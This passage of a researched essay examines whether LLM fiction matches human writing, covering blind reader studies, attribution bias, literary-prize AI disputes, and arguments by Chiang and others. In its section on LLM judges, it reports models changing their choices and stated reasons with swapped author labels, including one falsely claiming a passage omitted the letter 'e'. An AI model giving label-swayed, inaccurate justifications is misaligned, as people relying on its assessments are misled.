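The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara tried a similar test on her own prose for an essay in *The New Yorker* in December 2025. She persuaded Chakrabarty to let her compete with an LLM trained on her work, and asked seven readers to tell its passages from those in a novel she had not yet published. According to Literary Hub's *Vauhini Vara and Karan Mahajan on When AI Tries to Sound*, one of the readers, the novelist Karan Mahajan, a friend of many years, could not tell her writing from the machine's. A mutual friend had predicted that he would do much better than the others.

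Vara prides herself on doing something new in every project, so she was troubled that a model given only her earlier work could imitate her new novel. Most likely, the novel has more in common with the old ones than she had thought. But she also made the test hard on purpose by including a couple of her own passages that she thought might pass for AI. Her readers' mistakes are therefore weaker evidence about the novel as a whole than about its least distinctive pages.

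Chakrabarty and colleagues cite the essay as independent support for their findings. The reporting was independent, but it covered the same method, and the same researcher supplied the model. The essay also tested whether readers could recognise an author, which is different from testing preference, because people can prefer one of two texts even when they can't tell them apart.

Mahajan thinks that style matters more to authors than to readers. He suspects he might choose a machine's version of a Vara novel over a real one with a weak plot, if the machine's had a better story but less of her voice. Vara replied that style cannot be separated from the story, because a writer's choice of words depends on who is narrating and whom the narrator is addressing. If she is right, a test in which writers are given a plot and supply only the style leaves out much of what a novelist does.

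### What an imitation can show

One pair of excerpts, both imitating Marilynne Robinson, shows the limits of the task. The MFA writer begins, "Sometimes I wonder about the difference between craving something and fulfillment." The fine-tuned model begins, "Craving and its indulgence are really one and the same thing." Both then describe a berry, a woman called Sylvie who disappears, and a statue of a woman whom, unlike Lot's wife, lost children come to see.

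The model's version is more assured, and one expert praised the rhythm of a sentence in which the wind dies and the sun sinks. But the berry and the statue come from Robinson's novel *Housekeeping*, and the instructions supplied them to both the human writer and the model in a summary. GPT-4o may also have been trained on the novel, including the passage it was imitating. The researchers checked that the excerpts did not copy the novel's wording, but the model could still have drawn on it in subtler ways.

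Chakrabarty and Dhillon reply that the task still required originality, since a summary leaves every choice of word, syntax and emphasis to the writer. That seems right, for the same reason that someone who writes a commissioned sonnet deserves credit for the lines. In Boden's terms, the task called for exploratory creativity, because a good excerpt had to be a new passage within Robinson's style. An excerpt that changed the rules of that style could still have won on quality, because judges rating quality saw only the two competing texts. But it would not have followed the instructions, and it would probably have lost on style, where judges compared it with Robinson's own prose.

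The experiment is strong evidence that an LLM can write a literary paragraph as well as talented young writers can when both are imitating an established author. It does not show whether an LLM or the MFA writers could develop a voice as distinctive as Robinson's. The researchers did not ask judges to compare the imitations with Robinson's own prose, because judges might have recognised it or found it online. Literary Hub's introduction is therefore wrong to say that students preferred the imitations "to the writers themselves".

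In *A simple question about AI and art*, Mauk asks why nearly all attempts to prove that AI can make literature use short excerpts and models trained to imitate particular people. Part of the answer is practical. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say that a short excerpt isolates voice and quality, which a writer has to sustain in any longer work, and that LLMs could not yet write a good long narrative unaided.

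In March 2026 *The New York Times* published a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI's. Claude chose the human passages and then wrote its own versions. In *AI or Humans?*, mleddy (2026) objects that some of the human samples were not especially good, and that readers of modern American poetry would recognise one of them at once. FlowingData's *AI or human writing passages* (2026) adds that such short passages do not need to stay coherent for long, and guesses that longer ones would favour human writers for now.

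### Complete stories

A complete story is a harder test than an excerpt because it needs an idea and an ending. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* describes a test arranged by the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence, in which he and three other professional writers each wrote a very short story about a demon and ChatGPT 5 wrote four more. ChatGPT's stories did well, which a critic who read all eight attributed partly to the weakness of the human ones (*AIs can beat human fiction writers*).

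The same critic's complaint about the story by Robin Hobb, an acclaimed fantasy writer, shows that a set topic can disadvantage a writer who tries to surprise readers. Hobb waits until the end to reveal that a father is angry with his daughter because she has summoned a demon. The twist could not work on a reader who knew the subject in advance and had already read seven stories about demons.

*Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) compared two stories by ChatGPT-4o with one by Alberto Moravia, a celebrated twentieth-century novelist. The 20 readers, who did not know who wrote each story, slightly preferred ChatGPT's. With so few readers and only one human story, the result could easily have favoured Moravia.

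In a much larger study published in 2026, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*. Readers often rated the ChatGPT stories higher. The researchers told readers who had written the story, sometimes falsely, so this was not a blind test in the usual sense. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the best ratings went to AI stories that readers believed a person had written.

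Readers were also bad at guessing who the author was. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that they guessed correctly 39% of the time for the machine's stories and 52% for the human ones, and that people with a literary background did worse than others. The MFA writers, by contrast, strongly rejected prompted AI prose. But a literary background is a much looser category than a place at the Iowa Writers' Workshop, and the two groups answered different questions about different texts.

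As with the 30 fine-tuned excerpts, many readers judged only a few texts. Three stories cannot represent all human fiction, and a different three might have beaten ChatGPT. Because each person read only one story, nobody could notice whether the machine's stories resembled one another. Elkins cites a study by Rettberg and Wigers in which one model wrote 11,800 stories from a single prompt. In most of them, someone in a small town settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition and organising community events.

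Longer stories by humans and machines differ in storytelling as well as in style. *StoryScope* (2026) describes a program that sorted complete stories, typically several thousand words long, into human and AI work. On a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, it scored 93 out of 100 using only narrative choices and 86 using only style. Human stories were longer on average, but the narrative score did not change when the researchers matched the two groups for length.

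The program did not judge which stories were better, so the difference it found is not necessarily a fault. Still, the result suggests caution about the excerpt experiments. Fine-tuning removed the signs of machine writing from the sentences, but the summary supplied the events of the passage. Nobody has shown that fine-tuning would also change how a model builds a story when it has to invent one.

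Elkins argues that LLMs have most trouble with plot. In good fiction an event should surprise readers when it happens and seem inevitable when they look back. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy's letter shocks Elizabeth, but Jane Austen has already planted clues that Wickham is evasive. A writer has to know the ending to plant such clues, whereas an LLM ordinarily writes from beginning to end in one pass. Elkins cites Anthropic research which found that a model composing a rhyming couplet picks out possible rhyme words before it starts the line. Models do plan, then, but in that case only a line or two ahead. Elkins grants that outlines and repeated revision can help.

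There is still little evidence on whole novels. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), one of the researchers behind the MFA experiment says that coherence over a whole book is a harder test than voice, and that the team is studying it next. Elkins's laboratory is evaluating complete AI-written novels, and its preliminary finding is that the same model writes markedly different fiction depending on how people prompt it, what access they have to it and how they organise the work. A dull novel from a chatbot's default settings may therefore reflect the method as much as the model.

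## How does knowing or suspecting that a machine wrote a text change its reception?

Ordinary readers, unlike those in blind comparisons, see a name on the cover and may have heard something about how the author works. What people have heard about an author can change how they judge the same text, an effect researchers call attribution bias. Calling it a bias implies that the change is a mistake, which is open to dispute.

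The effect is older than LLMs. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) mentions a 1991 experiment in which people read the same metaphors, attributed either to a famous twentieth-century poet or to a computer program. They found the metaphors more meaningful, and understood them faster, when they believed a poet had written them.

### One bus ride in thirty styles

Haverals and Martin ran their own test in the spring of 2025, using *Exercises in Style* (1947) by the French writer Raymond Queneau. The book tells the same trivial story 99 times, in a different style each time. Someone gets on a bus, argues with another passenger, and later gets advice about clothes from a friend. The versions include a sonnet, a dream and one in Cockney.

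The researchers picked 30 versions from Barbara Wright's English translation. For each one, they gave GPT-4 the plainest version of the story and a short instruction, such as to rewrite it as science fiction, and kept whatever it wrote. Then 556 people each compared five pairs of passages, with one passage in each pair by Queneau and the other by GPT-4, and chose the one that better fitted the style. Some saw no labels, some saw true labels, and others saw labels with the two names swapped.

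Thirteen LLMs did the same task. In a second experiment, each of 14 LLMs judged versions written by all 14, again against Queneau's. The table shows how often the judges chose the machine's passage.

| Labels | 556 people | 13 LLMs | 14 LLMs judging 14 LLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% | 54.5% |
| True | 47.8% | 29.8% | 39.9% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% | 65.7% |
| Swapped minus true | 13.7 points | 34.3 points | 25.8 points |

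The 13.7-point gap is between readers who saw true labels and readers who saw swapped ones. Compared with no labels, true labels lowered GPT-4's share of choices by 7.5 points. Readers without labels also took longer, about 116 seconds against 90, which suggests that some readers with labels used them as a shortcut.

The paper's title refers to a halo around human authors, but we cannot tell a halo from a penalty for machines, because every labelled pair carried both labels. The human label also named Queneau, so some readers may have deferred to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and again with a label that credited "an award-winning AI", and got similar results. But they ran these repeats only on LLMs, so we do not know how much of the result for human readers depends on Queneau's name.

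People did not always prefer the text credited to Queneau. One of the exercises is a lipogram, a text that avoids a given letter, here "e". Wright's translation never uses the letter, but GPT-4's version uses it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when the labels were true, and six of 33 chose it when the labels credited it to Queneau. The groups were small, but the result makes sense, since anyone can check a lipogram by looking for the letter.

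### Judges that change their reasons

The labels did sway the LLMs' choices on the lipogram. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 attempts when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when they were swapped. GPT-4o mini justified its choice with the claim that the passage left out the letter "e".

All 13 models showed a stronger bias against the AI label than people did on average. In the second experiment the bias appeared whichever model had written the passage, although it varied between pairings, from 7 points in favour of the AI label to 70 points against it.

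The models also had to justify their choices. Queneau's science fiction version includes a Martian and untranslated alien words such as "vrxtz", while GPT-4's turns the bus into a shuttle and the overcoat into a "space jacket". Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented words when the labels were true but dismissed them as excessive when the labels were swapped. Haverals and Martin collected 5,846 pairs of judgments in which the same model compared the same two passages, once with true labels and once with swapped ones. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of the pairs.

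When rule-following came up in both of a model's judgments, the argument switched to favouring the other passage about 30% of the time. Arguments about clarity switched only 9% of the time, perhaps because a text that is hard to follow remains so whoever wrote it.

Haverals and Martin warn that the models wrote these justifications after choosing, so the stated reasons may not have caused the choices. They suggest that training on human feedback teaches models to defer to people, and that the training text often mentions AI alongside criticism. They tested neither idea. Whatever the cause, researchers who use LLMs to mark stories should first remove any mention of the author.

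### Six minutes or two and a half hours

A smaller experiment found much less bias in people. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 300 Americans one of two cheerful stories about summer, each about 200 words long. A line above the story credited it to "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" for one group and to "Claude, an AI system specialized in creative writing" for another, while a third group saw no author line. Claude had written both stories.

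Readers rated the story from 1 to 7 for creativity, originality and enjoyment, and for how likely they were to recommend it. It averaged 4.72 when credited to J. Taylor, 4.52 when credited to Claude and 4.37 with no author line. Chance could easily explain differences of that size. Todasco and Cesare had expected the story with no author line to score between the other two, but it came last.

The label greatly changed how long readers thought the story had taken to write. Their average estimate was 148 minutes when it was credited to J. Taylor, 75 minutes when no author was named and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. (These are geometric means, which keep a few huge guesses from dominating.) Even six minutes was too high, since an LLM writes 200 words in seconds.

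Readers who guessed that the story took longer to write also tended to enjoy it more, with a correlation of 0.29. Psychologists call the tendency to infer quality from effort the effort heuristic. But if perceived effort had determined enjoyment here, cutting the estimate from two and a half hours to six minutes should have reduced enjoyment a good deal, and it did not. People who like a story may instead assume that it took a long time to write. Readers may also expect less of a machine, and so be pleased with a decent story that it wrote in six minutes.

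### Why the experiments disagree

Todasco and Cesare's result is closer to the others than it looks. Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans ran 16 experiments with a total of 27,491 people, according to the abstract in Lewis (2026, *Selling Advice*). They had participants read text written by ChatGPT and varied what they said about its author. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* reports that an AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average.

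A fall of 6.2% from J. Taylor's 4.72 would be about 0.29 points. Todasco and Cesare observed a fall of 0.20, or about 4%. Given how much their readers' ratings varied, they would have needed roughly 370 readers under each label for a good chance of detecting a fall of 0.29, but they had about 80. They acknowledge that their study could detect medium effects but not small ones, so their result is as consistent with a small penalty as with none.

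Raj and his colleagues also found no clear effect at first. Raj, Berg and Seamans (2023), in *Art-ificial Intelligence*, reported that an AI label made no meaningful difference. The *Online Appendix* to their later paper describes an experiment, also from March 2023, in which 1,342 people read poems and the result depended on the statistical method. Later experiments with prose by GPT-4 showed clearer penalties. The researchers suggest that the text, the better model or the fading novelty of ChatGPT could explain the change.

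The two tasks also differ. Haverals and Martin asked people to choose between two passages side by side, and anyone who could not decide may have gone with the label. A slight preference for one label can therefore change many choices while barely changing a rating out of seven.

It is less clear whether the kind of text matters. Raj and colleagues expected a larger penalty for stories with human characters, and one experiment found a smaller penalty for stories about aliens. When they repeated it with new stories, the penalty for alien stories was no longer smaller, and the penalty for animal stories was larger.

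Readers' attitudes to AI seem to influence how they respond to the label. Todasco and Cesare found that readers who liked AI were much more willing to recommend the story when the label said Claude, while those who disliked AI preferred to recommend it when the label said J. Taylor. The average effect across both groups can therefore be near zero even if the label affects many individuals, and it will depend on who takes part. Attitudes to AI also change over time, so the results of Raj and colleagues, who finished collecting data in June 2024, may be out of date.

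Some readers also hardly notice the label. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of the 300 readers could not say afterwards who the author was supposed to be, although most of them had understood the story. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis, so inattention cannot explain the small difference among the rest. Their inattention suggests that a discreet notice on a real book would have even less effect.

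Readers who rate a text lower because they think an AI wrote it don't always give it less time, money or effort. In Abel and Johnson's *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), 654 people began an AI-written story in the style of the American author Jason Brown. Some were told that a person had written it, and others that an AI had. Those who thought it was by an AI rated it lower, but Abel and Johnson found no difference in how long people spent reading, or in how much money or work they would give to finish it. In Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), they conclude that many people seem unwilling to "put their money where their beliefs are". Raj and colleagues let readers give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece, and the label made no difference.

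The sums were tiny, so this is weak evidence about book sales. But it raises the possibility that readers give AI-labelled stories low marks partly to express disapproval of AI.

### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

In these experiments the researchers knew who had written what. In public disputes, readers usually have to guess.

Each year the judges of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize choose five regional winners, then an overall winner. The literary magazine *Granta* had published the regional winners since 2012 and did so again in May 2026. According to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*, the judges called the language of the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove", "precise yet richly evocative".

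Within a week, people on social media were saying that an AI had written it. Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026) explains that much of their evidence was stylistic, such as the number of dashes (about 28 in 3,385 words) and the habit of describing things as "not this, but that". Scroll.in reports that a researcher at Pangram, which makes an AI detector, then said that three of the five winning stories seemed to be partly or wholly written by AI. She did not say this of any winning story from before 2025. The writers strongly rejected the accusations.

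*Granta* also put the Caribbean story into Claude and got the answer that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". The magazine later ended all its outside publishing partnerships, including the one with the prize, "for the sake of our own editorial integrity".

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed all five regional winners and examined their drafts, notes and time-stamped files. It chose not to use AI detectors, partly because it had concerns about consent when the work is unpublished. In June its director-general, Farook (2026), announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". The Caribbean story then won the overall prize, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported.

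A detector compares a text with the kind of prose that machines write, so it can wrongly flag a person who writes in a similar style. More than 7,800 people entered the competition. If all of them had written their own stories, a detector that was wrong about one human story in a hundred would have flagged about 78 people. Kejera (2026), in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story*, argues that detectors are also biased against people who write "non-standard" English.

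The earlier winners came from the same regions and were not flagged, which is some evidence against that explanation here. It does not show that the detector was right about any story in 2026. The drafts and dated files are more direct evidence because they concern how these writers worked.

Opinions of the story divided along with opinions about its origin. Marlon James, a Jamaican novelist who won the Booker Prize, told people to forget about AI for a moment and mocked the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports that the chair of the judges still called the story original and "deeply moving" when it won. We cannot tell how much suspicion affected the critics, since most of them presumably first read the story because of the accusation, and some might have disliked it anyway.

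A similar dispute followed in the autumn. *The Atlantic* reported that Pangram had flagged all of the story that won the Caine Prize for African Writing, except a quotation from a poem. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the winner denied using AI and called the work "a deeply personal story". The award stood after a digital forensic investigator examined the drafts. According to the Caine Prize's *Press* page, the four drafts represented up to 27 hours of writing and editing, and the review found no evidence of generative AI.

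NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026) reports that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite, which has raised questions about bias. The cases don't show whether race influenced who came under suspicion, because we don't know how often people checked comparable prizes won mainly by white authors.

Suspicion can harm people who have never used AI. Global Voices describes a secondary school pupil in Trinidad whose school runs coursework through an AI checker. The checker flags her work as AI-written if she writes too well, so she makes deliberate mistakes and loses marks for them.

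### Shy Girl

*Shy Girl* is a horror novel about a woman whom a rich man keeps as a pet in exchange for paying off her debts. Its author self-published it in February 2025, and Orbit, an imprint of the large publisher Hachette, later bought it. Wall's *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* traces the suspicion of AI use to a mid-2025 Reddit post by someone who claimed to be a book editor. The poster complained that almost every noun had an adjective, that descriptions came in threes and that similes were everywhere.

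In 2026 *The New York Times* approached Hachette with what it said was evidence that the novel was AI-generated. Hachette said it had reviewed the text at length, and withdrew the book in the United States and Britain. The author denies using AI to write the novel. She says an acquaintance she hired to work on the earlier, self-published version used AI tools.

Nobody has publicly established how the book was written, and Hachette has made no definitive statement about it. Wall points out that American copyright requires a human author, so a publisher might withdraw a book because it was unsure whether copyright would cover the text. To the public, though, a withdrawal looks like confirmation that a machine wrote the book.

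The two cases ended differently partly because the Foundation had to decide whether to take away a prize, while Hachette had to decide whether to sell a book. The Foundation asked for evidence about how the stories were written, but doubt can be enough to stop a sale. Writers now have good reason to keep their drafts. In November 2026 a novelist whose agent had reportedly dropped her book denied using AI and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it, according to The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book*.

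### When is the source a fair ground of judgment?

A Global Voices article quotes a friend of its writer, who asked whether a good story becomes less good if it turns out to be by an AI. The writer thought it does, because such a story lacks the authenticity of human experience. On the product-first view it does not, because the words are the same.

Whether this change is a bias depends partly on what the reader is judging. The author's identity is irrelevant to whether a lipogram avoids the letter "e" or a plot makes sense, so anyone who changes their answer on learning it is biased. Some of the measured penalty seems to be of this kind. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues told half the readers to judge a piece by its artistry and the other half by its objective quality and coherence. The AI label lowered the ratings about as much in both groups.

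Even a reader who cares only about the text can have a reason to look at the author's name, though. When a poem contains a baffling image, the reader has to decide whether to spend ten minutes on it. Suppose six in ten of a poet's baffling images have turned out to be worth the trouble, and only two in ten of a chatbot's. Then it makes sense to be more patient with the poet. But this reason depends on the chatbot's record, which may improve, and it no longer applies once the reader has spent the ten minutes.

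Information about effort is relevant to a different judgment, how impressive the text is as an achievement. Covering 26 miles in two and a half hours is impressive on foot but not by car. Similarly, someone who admires a story partly as a feat of skill can reasonably admire it less on learning that it took a few seconds to produce, without thinking any sentence in it worse. Someone who takes the process-first view of creativity is also consistent in lowering a creativity rating after seeing an AI label. Researchers who count every such drop as bias are assuming the product-first view.

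But effort is a poor guide to a text's quality. Two men wrote the Ern Malley poems in a day, and the poems are in a major anthology. The Caine Prize needed its 27 hours of drafts to show that a person had written the story, but the time spent is not evidence of whether the story deserved to win.

Readers may also care about what the writer risked. A person who writes about their own family's poverty may embarrass their relatives or make a mistake that their neighbours will notice. An LLM has no family or neighbours, so it takes neither risk. If people read such a story partly as testimony, they lose something when they learn that nobody lived through it. The argument is weaker for fiction in general, since novelists often write well about things that never happened to them.

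If readers were mainly responding to this loss, the penalty should be largest for stories that sound like personal experience. Raj and colleagues tested this by comparing first-person with third-person writing. The penalty on enjoyment was larger for first-person pieces in one experiment and perhaps slightly larger in another, but there was no clear difference on quality or creativity. Most of the penalty seems to apply to AI writing in general. It went along with a lower sense of the work's authenticity, but this fits either interpretation, because people may call a text inauthentic simply after hearing that an AI wrote it.

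Dishonesty gives a stronger reason for a lower opinion, but of the author rather than the text. Someone who secretly broke a competition's rules would wrong the other entrants even if the story were excellent, and the judges could fairly take the prize back while still admiring the story. Judging the author this way requires knowing that they broke the rules. A reader who has only seen a detector's score and some complaints about dashes has much less to go on than a participant in an experiment, who is told plainly who wrote the text.

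Punishing any use of AI also gives writers a reason to hide it. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that readers rated essays and stories lower after learning of AI help, especially when the AI had written new content. Distinguishing between kinds of AI help would be sensible, but Raj and colleagues found a similar penalty whether they described the AI as the author or as a tool that a person had used.

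A writer who admits to a little help may therefore suffer about as much as one who admits to a lot, and a writer who says nothing suffers only if somebody finds out. Wall wants publishers to be open about AI use and warns that the current distrust encourages people to hide it. If they do, readers will know less about the effort, risk and honesty behind a text and will have to rely more on suspicion.

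## Why do many writers and literary scholars dismiss machine writing?

Ordinary readers mark a text down only slightly, on average, when they are told that an AI wrote it, but professional writers tend to be far more hostile. In early 2025 Cambridge researchers surveyed 258 published British novelists, and 97% were "extremely negative" about AI writing whole novels, according to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*. But a third used AI in their own work, mostly for tasks such as looking up facts, and 80% of all respondents, who included agents and editors, agreed that AI benefits parts of society.

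Twenty-four Chinese literary magazines jointly pledged in August 2026 to refuse any work that an AI wrote or substantially helped with, the Shanghai news site The Paper reported in *24家文学刊物联合声明* (2026). They count polishing as substantial help. They will check submissions by eye and with detection software, permanently blacklist anyone they catch, and share the names with one another.

The editors argued that literature needs an author's labour, feeling and thought, that putting your name to an AI's text is plagiarism, and that the flood of such texts takes space from little-known writers. Only the claim about feeling and thought bears on whether a machine can be creative. Signing a machine's poem as your own is dishonest however good the poem is, and brilliant machine stories would crowd out little-known writers even more than dull ones would.

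Two months later China's national alliance of literary journals, whose members include *People's Literature* and *Harvest*, took a narrower step. Ziniu News's *全国文学报刊联盟要求作者投稿前签署《原创承诺书》* (2026) describes a statement that authors must now sign before publication. The statement covers copying, duplicate submission and undisclosed sources, and one clause rules out substantial ghostwriting by AI. The alliance thus treats AI as a question of honesty, and a journal could enforce the rule without taking a view on what machines can write.

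### Who makes the choices?

The American science fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *The New Yorker* in August 2024 that AI isn't going to make art. He developed the argument in an interview with Erickson (2025), in *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention*. Chiang thinks of art as "a concentrated form of intention". A good writer has thought about every sentence, whereas someone who types a 50-word prompt and receives a 5,000-word story has supplied one word for every hundred in the story.

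Chiang compares the prompter to a customer at a kiosk with a vast library behind it. The customer types in a plot idea, and a hidden librarian finds the closest book, changes the names and hands it over. Chiang argues that the customer is no more the book's author than someone who thinks of a flying car is its inventor. But Chiang does count someone who reads the library's books and then writes a novel as an author, even if the novel is derivative or clichéd.

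The kiosk analogy is convincing about the customer but less convincing about the machine. An author made all the choices in the book behind the kiosk, but when an LLM writes a passage that matches nothing in its training text, no earlier author made the choices in it. Chiang grants that LLMs may stray further from their sources than the librarian does, and says this doesn't change the ethics. That seems right about whether the customer may claim the book, but it doesn't settle whether the LLM did anything creative.

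Ted Chiang holds that AI makes no decisions, according to the Asian American Initiative's *Award-winning author Ted Chiang to Columbia students* (2026). An LLM selects one word over others thousands of times in a story, so he presumably means that a selection is a decision only if it serves the selector's own purpose. His argument against machine creativity therefore depends on the condition that creativity requires intentional agency. Someone who rejects that condition can still accept everything he says about people who prompt LLMs.

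Chiang thinks writers can use AI as a source of ideas, much as Philip K. Dick plotted *The Man in the High Castle* by tossing coins and consulting the *I Ching*, an ancient Chinese book of divination. Dick still had to write the novel. For anything beyond ideas, Chiang thinks a prompt gives too little control. A pilot's yoke moves in more ways than a steering wheel because a plane does, and a good tool for artists would similarly need to offer as many kinds of control as the work requires.

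The novelist Christopher Sorrentino's experience is difficult to reconcile with this view. In The Yale Review's *How LLMs Set My Fiction Free*, he describes abandoning one novel and working joylessly on another before he began to play with text generators. For the story "Almost Infinite", he gave GPT-4 the idea of eight people choosing their seats at a holiday meal. It wrote a 400-word draft, which he had it rewrite in different styles. He picked eight of about twenty versions and revised them line by line.

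Another story, "Housewife Studies", is about twenty pages long and drew on more than eighty pages of exchanges with GPT-2, a much older model. GPT-2 had a character say she was not sorry for what she had done to Lance, though the story did not yet have a character called Lance. Sorrentino kept prompting to find out who he was, and in the finished version Lance is an absent figure who affects the lives of at least four characters.

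Few people would say that Sorrentino made too few choices. He made most of them after GPT-2 had generated the text, by selecting and revising, and Chiang's comparison with steering wheels leaves this out. Sorrentino points to precedents such as William Burroughs's cut-ups and Sol LeWitt's wall drawings, which assistants made from written instructions. But Sorrentino's stories support Chiang's premise that art takes many choices, and they don't show that GPT-2 was creative. Sorrentino calls what the machine gave him "literally unoriginal material".

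In *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, Dancey-Downs reports that a new French prize for fiction written by LLMs, the Prix Pascal de Littérature IA, requires entrants to submit their prompts and explain their process. Dancey-Downs considers the prize a provocation, but the rule would at least let the judges see how much each entrant, rather than the LLM, had decided.

Chiang also makes an argument about audiences. He imagines a machine that produces a profoundly moving picture every time someone presses a button. He doubts that anyone could respond to each picture as they might to Picasso's *Guernica*, because knowing that you can press the button again makes every picture disposable. He concludes that the value of art does not lie wholly in the object, openly rejecting the product-first view. A defender of that view can reply that the thousandth picture may be as good as the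 first, and only the viewer has grown tired. Chiang's argument is about why we value art, and it would still apply if the machine were creative.

### A life to write from

At a forum in Guangdong in September 2026, reported in *当AI可以写一切 文学还剩下什么？* (Xiong and Yan, 2026), the critic Huang Dehai said that AI lacks the experience of having a body that will die and needing some release from that condition. The novelist Wang Weilian added that now algorithms have made fine phrases easy to produce, writers should return to what they have lived through and can imagine.

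LLMs have plenty of information about death because people have written about it constantly, so the objection cannot be that they lack it. Ingram's *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* reports that the British novelist Jeanette Winterson accepts that machines cannot feel but thinks they can be "taught what feeling feels like". A stronger version of the objection is that the words have no consequences for the model. A poet writing about a parent's death may be trying to come to terms with it, and this affects which lines the poet can bear to keep.

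Human writers often describe things they haven't experienced. Stephen Crane wrote *The Red Badge of Courage* before he had seen a battle, and writers describe death without having gone through it. Huang could answer that Crane had felt fear in other situations and could draw on that. This reply would preserve the objection but make it hard to test, because every human writer has life experience and no LLM does.

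If an author's lived experience affects the writing itself, readers should be able to notice when it is missing, but in blind comparisons of short pieces they often can't. If the experience matters because of what readers know about the author, the objection that machines lack it is about the value of testimony, and would apply even if everyone agreed that a machine's poem was creative.

Some people at the forum disagreed. Zhang Tao, a journal editor, said that if writing becomes a collaboration with machines, readers should care about the quality of the work and the pleasure it gives rather than who produced it. Zeng Pan, who helps edit another journal, warned that literature could become more marginal if its institutions kept resisting AI.

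### Are LLMs trained to write kitsch?

Neither the argument from choices nor the argument from experience explains why machine writing should be bad in practice. The critic Henry Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed with Chiang that AI was not producing good art but disagreed that the technology made good art impossible. He thought it was still a mystery why models that were so capable elsewhere were doing so badly at poetry.

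*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller, 2026) offers an explanation based on the account of kitsch in a 1996 book by Tomas Kulka. In this account, kitsch depicts a subject, such as children running on grass, that reliably triggers a stock emotion. Its form is competent and conventional, so people recognise the subject at once, and it adds nothing to what they already associate with the subject. An Eiffel Tower fridge magnet, for example, reminds its owner of a happy time in Paris, but it does nothing for someone who has no connection with the place.

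Klinge and colleagues argue that each stage of training pushes an LLM towards conventional writing with broad appeal. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting likely continuations, which favours conventional phrasing. Broad emotions such as love and grief also appear in the training text more often than any particular complicated mixture of feelings. Training on human feedback then rewards whatever the raters like, which makes it "an engine for promoting outputs with mass appeal". They add that LLMs have no artistic intention, but their argument about training doesn't depend on this.

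To test the idea, they took ten winning stories of about 500 words each from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o reduced each story to a one-sentence premise, then wrote a new story from the premise without seeing the original. In a pilot study, 60 people chose the kitschier story in each pair without knowing which one GPT-4o had written, and their choices split almost evenly. The participants meant different things by "kitsch". In the main study, 101 people first picked one of four definitions and then each judged five pairs.

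| What the reader took "kitsch" to mean | Readers | Judgments that the AI story was kitschier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentimental or emotionally manipulative | 35 | 85.1% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% |
| Badly written or in poor taste | 22 | 31.8% |
| Quirky, for a particular taste | 27 | 42.2% |
| All readers | 101 | 59.5% |

The definitions in the top two rows match Kulka's criteria, and readers who chose them found the AI story kitschier about 80% of the time. Those who thought kitsch meant bad writing usually found the human story kitschier. Readers also enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of their choices. Those who took kitsch to mean easy reading had an 80% chance of preferring the AI story if they had called it kitschier, and a 52% chance if they had not. These readers seem to have liked the AI story partly because they found it kitschy.

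The method may have made the AI stories more sentimental than they needed to be. In one of the human stories, a man sits on a park bench, wincing as he sips from a hidden bottle, and the reader only gradually works out what happened to a girl called Bella. GPT-4o's premise for that story begins "A parent's heartbreaking guilt and despair". The story GPT-4o wrote from this has a whiskey bottle and a stuffed lion, and it ends with the father deciding that "maybe, just maybe" he can honour his daughter's memory by changing. A person who saw only that premise might have written something sentimental too.

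Klinge and colleagues call kitsch "an almost necessary consequence" of how developers now train LLMs, but their evidence, ten pairs of stories and one model from 2024, cannot establish that. In the MFA experiment, fine-tuning the same model on a single author's books removed most of its clichés, and the experts came to prefer its excerpts. Kulka holds that kitsch borrows styles that other artists invented, so Klinge and colleagues could reply that even a perfect imitation of Virginia Woolf is kitsch. By that standard, the MFA writers' imitations were also kitsch.

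This objection bears on creativity because a text that repeats familiar feelings in familiar forms is not very original, and many critics would say it has little value. But the objection is to particular texts, so it would no longer apply to a model that stopped writing kitsch. Sorrentino often mixes the current ChatGPT with more primitive models because the primitive models' output is more "off-kilter", which is what one would expect if later training had removed the strangeness.

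The result is also a reason to be cautious about blind comparisons that ask readers which text they enjoyed. This concern applies less to the MFA experiment, because its judges chose the excerpt they thought was better written.

### Income, consent and practice

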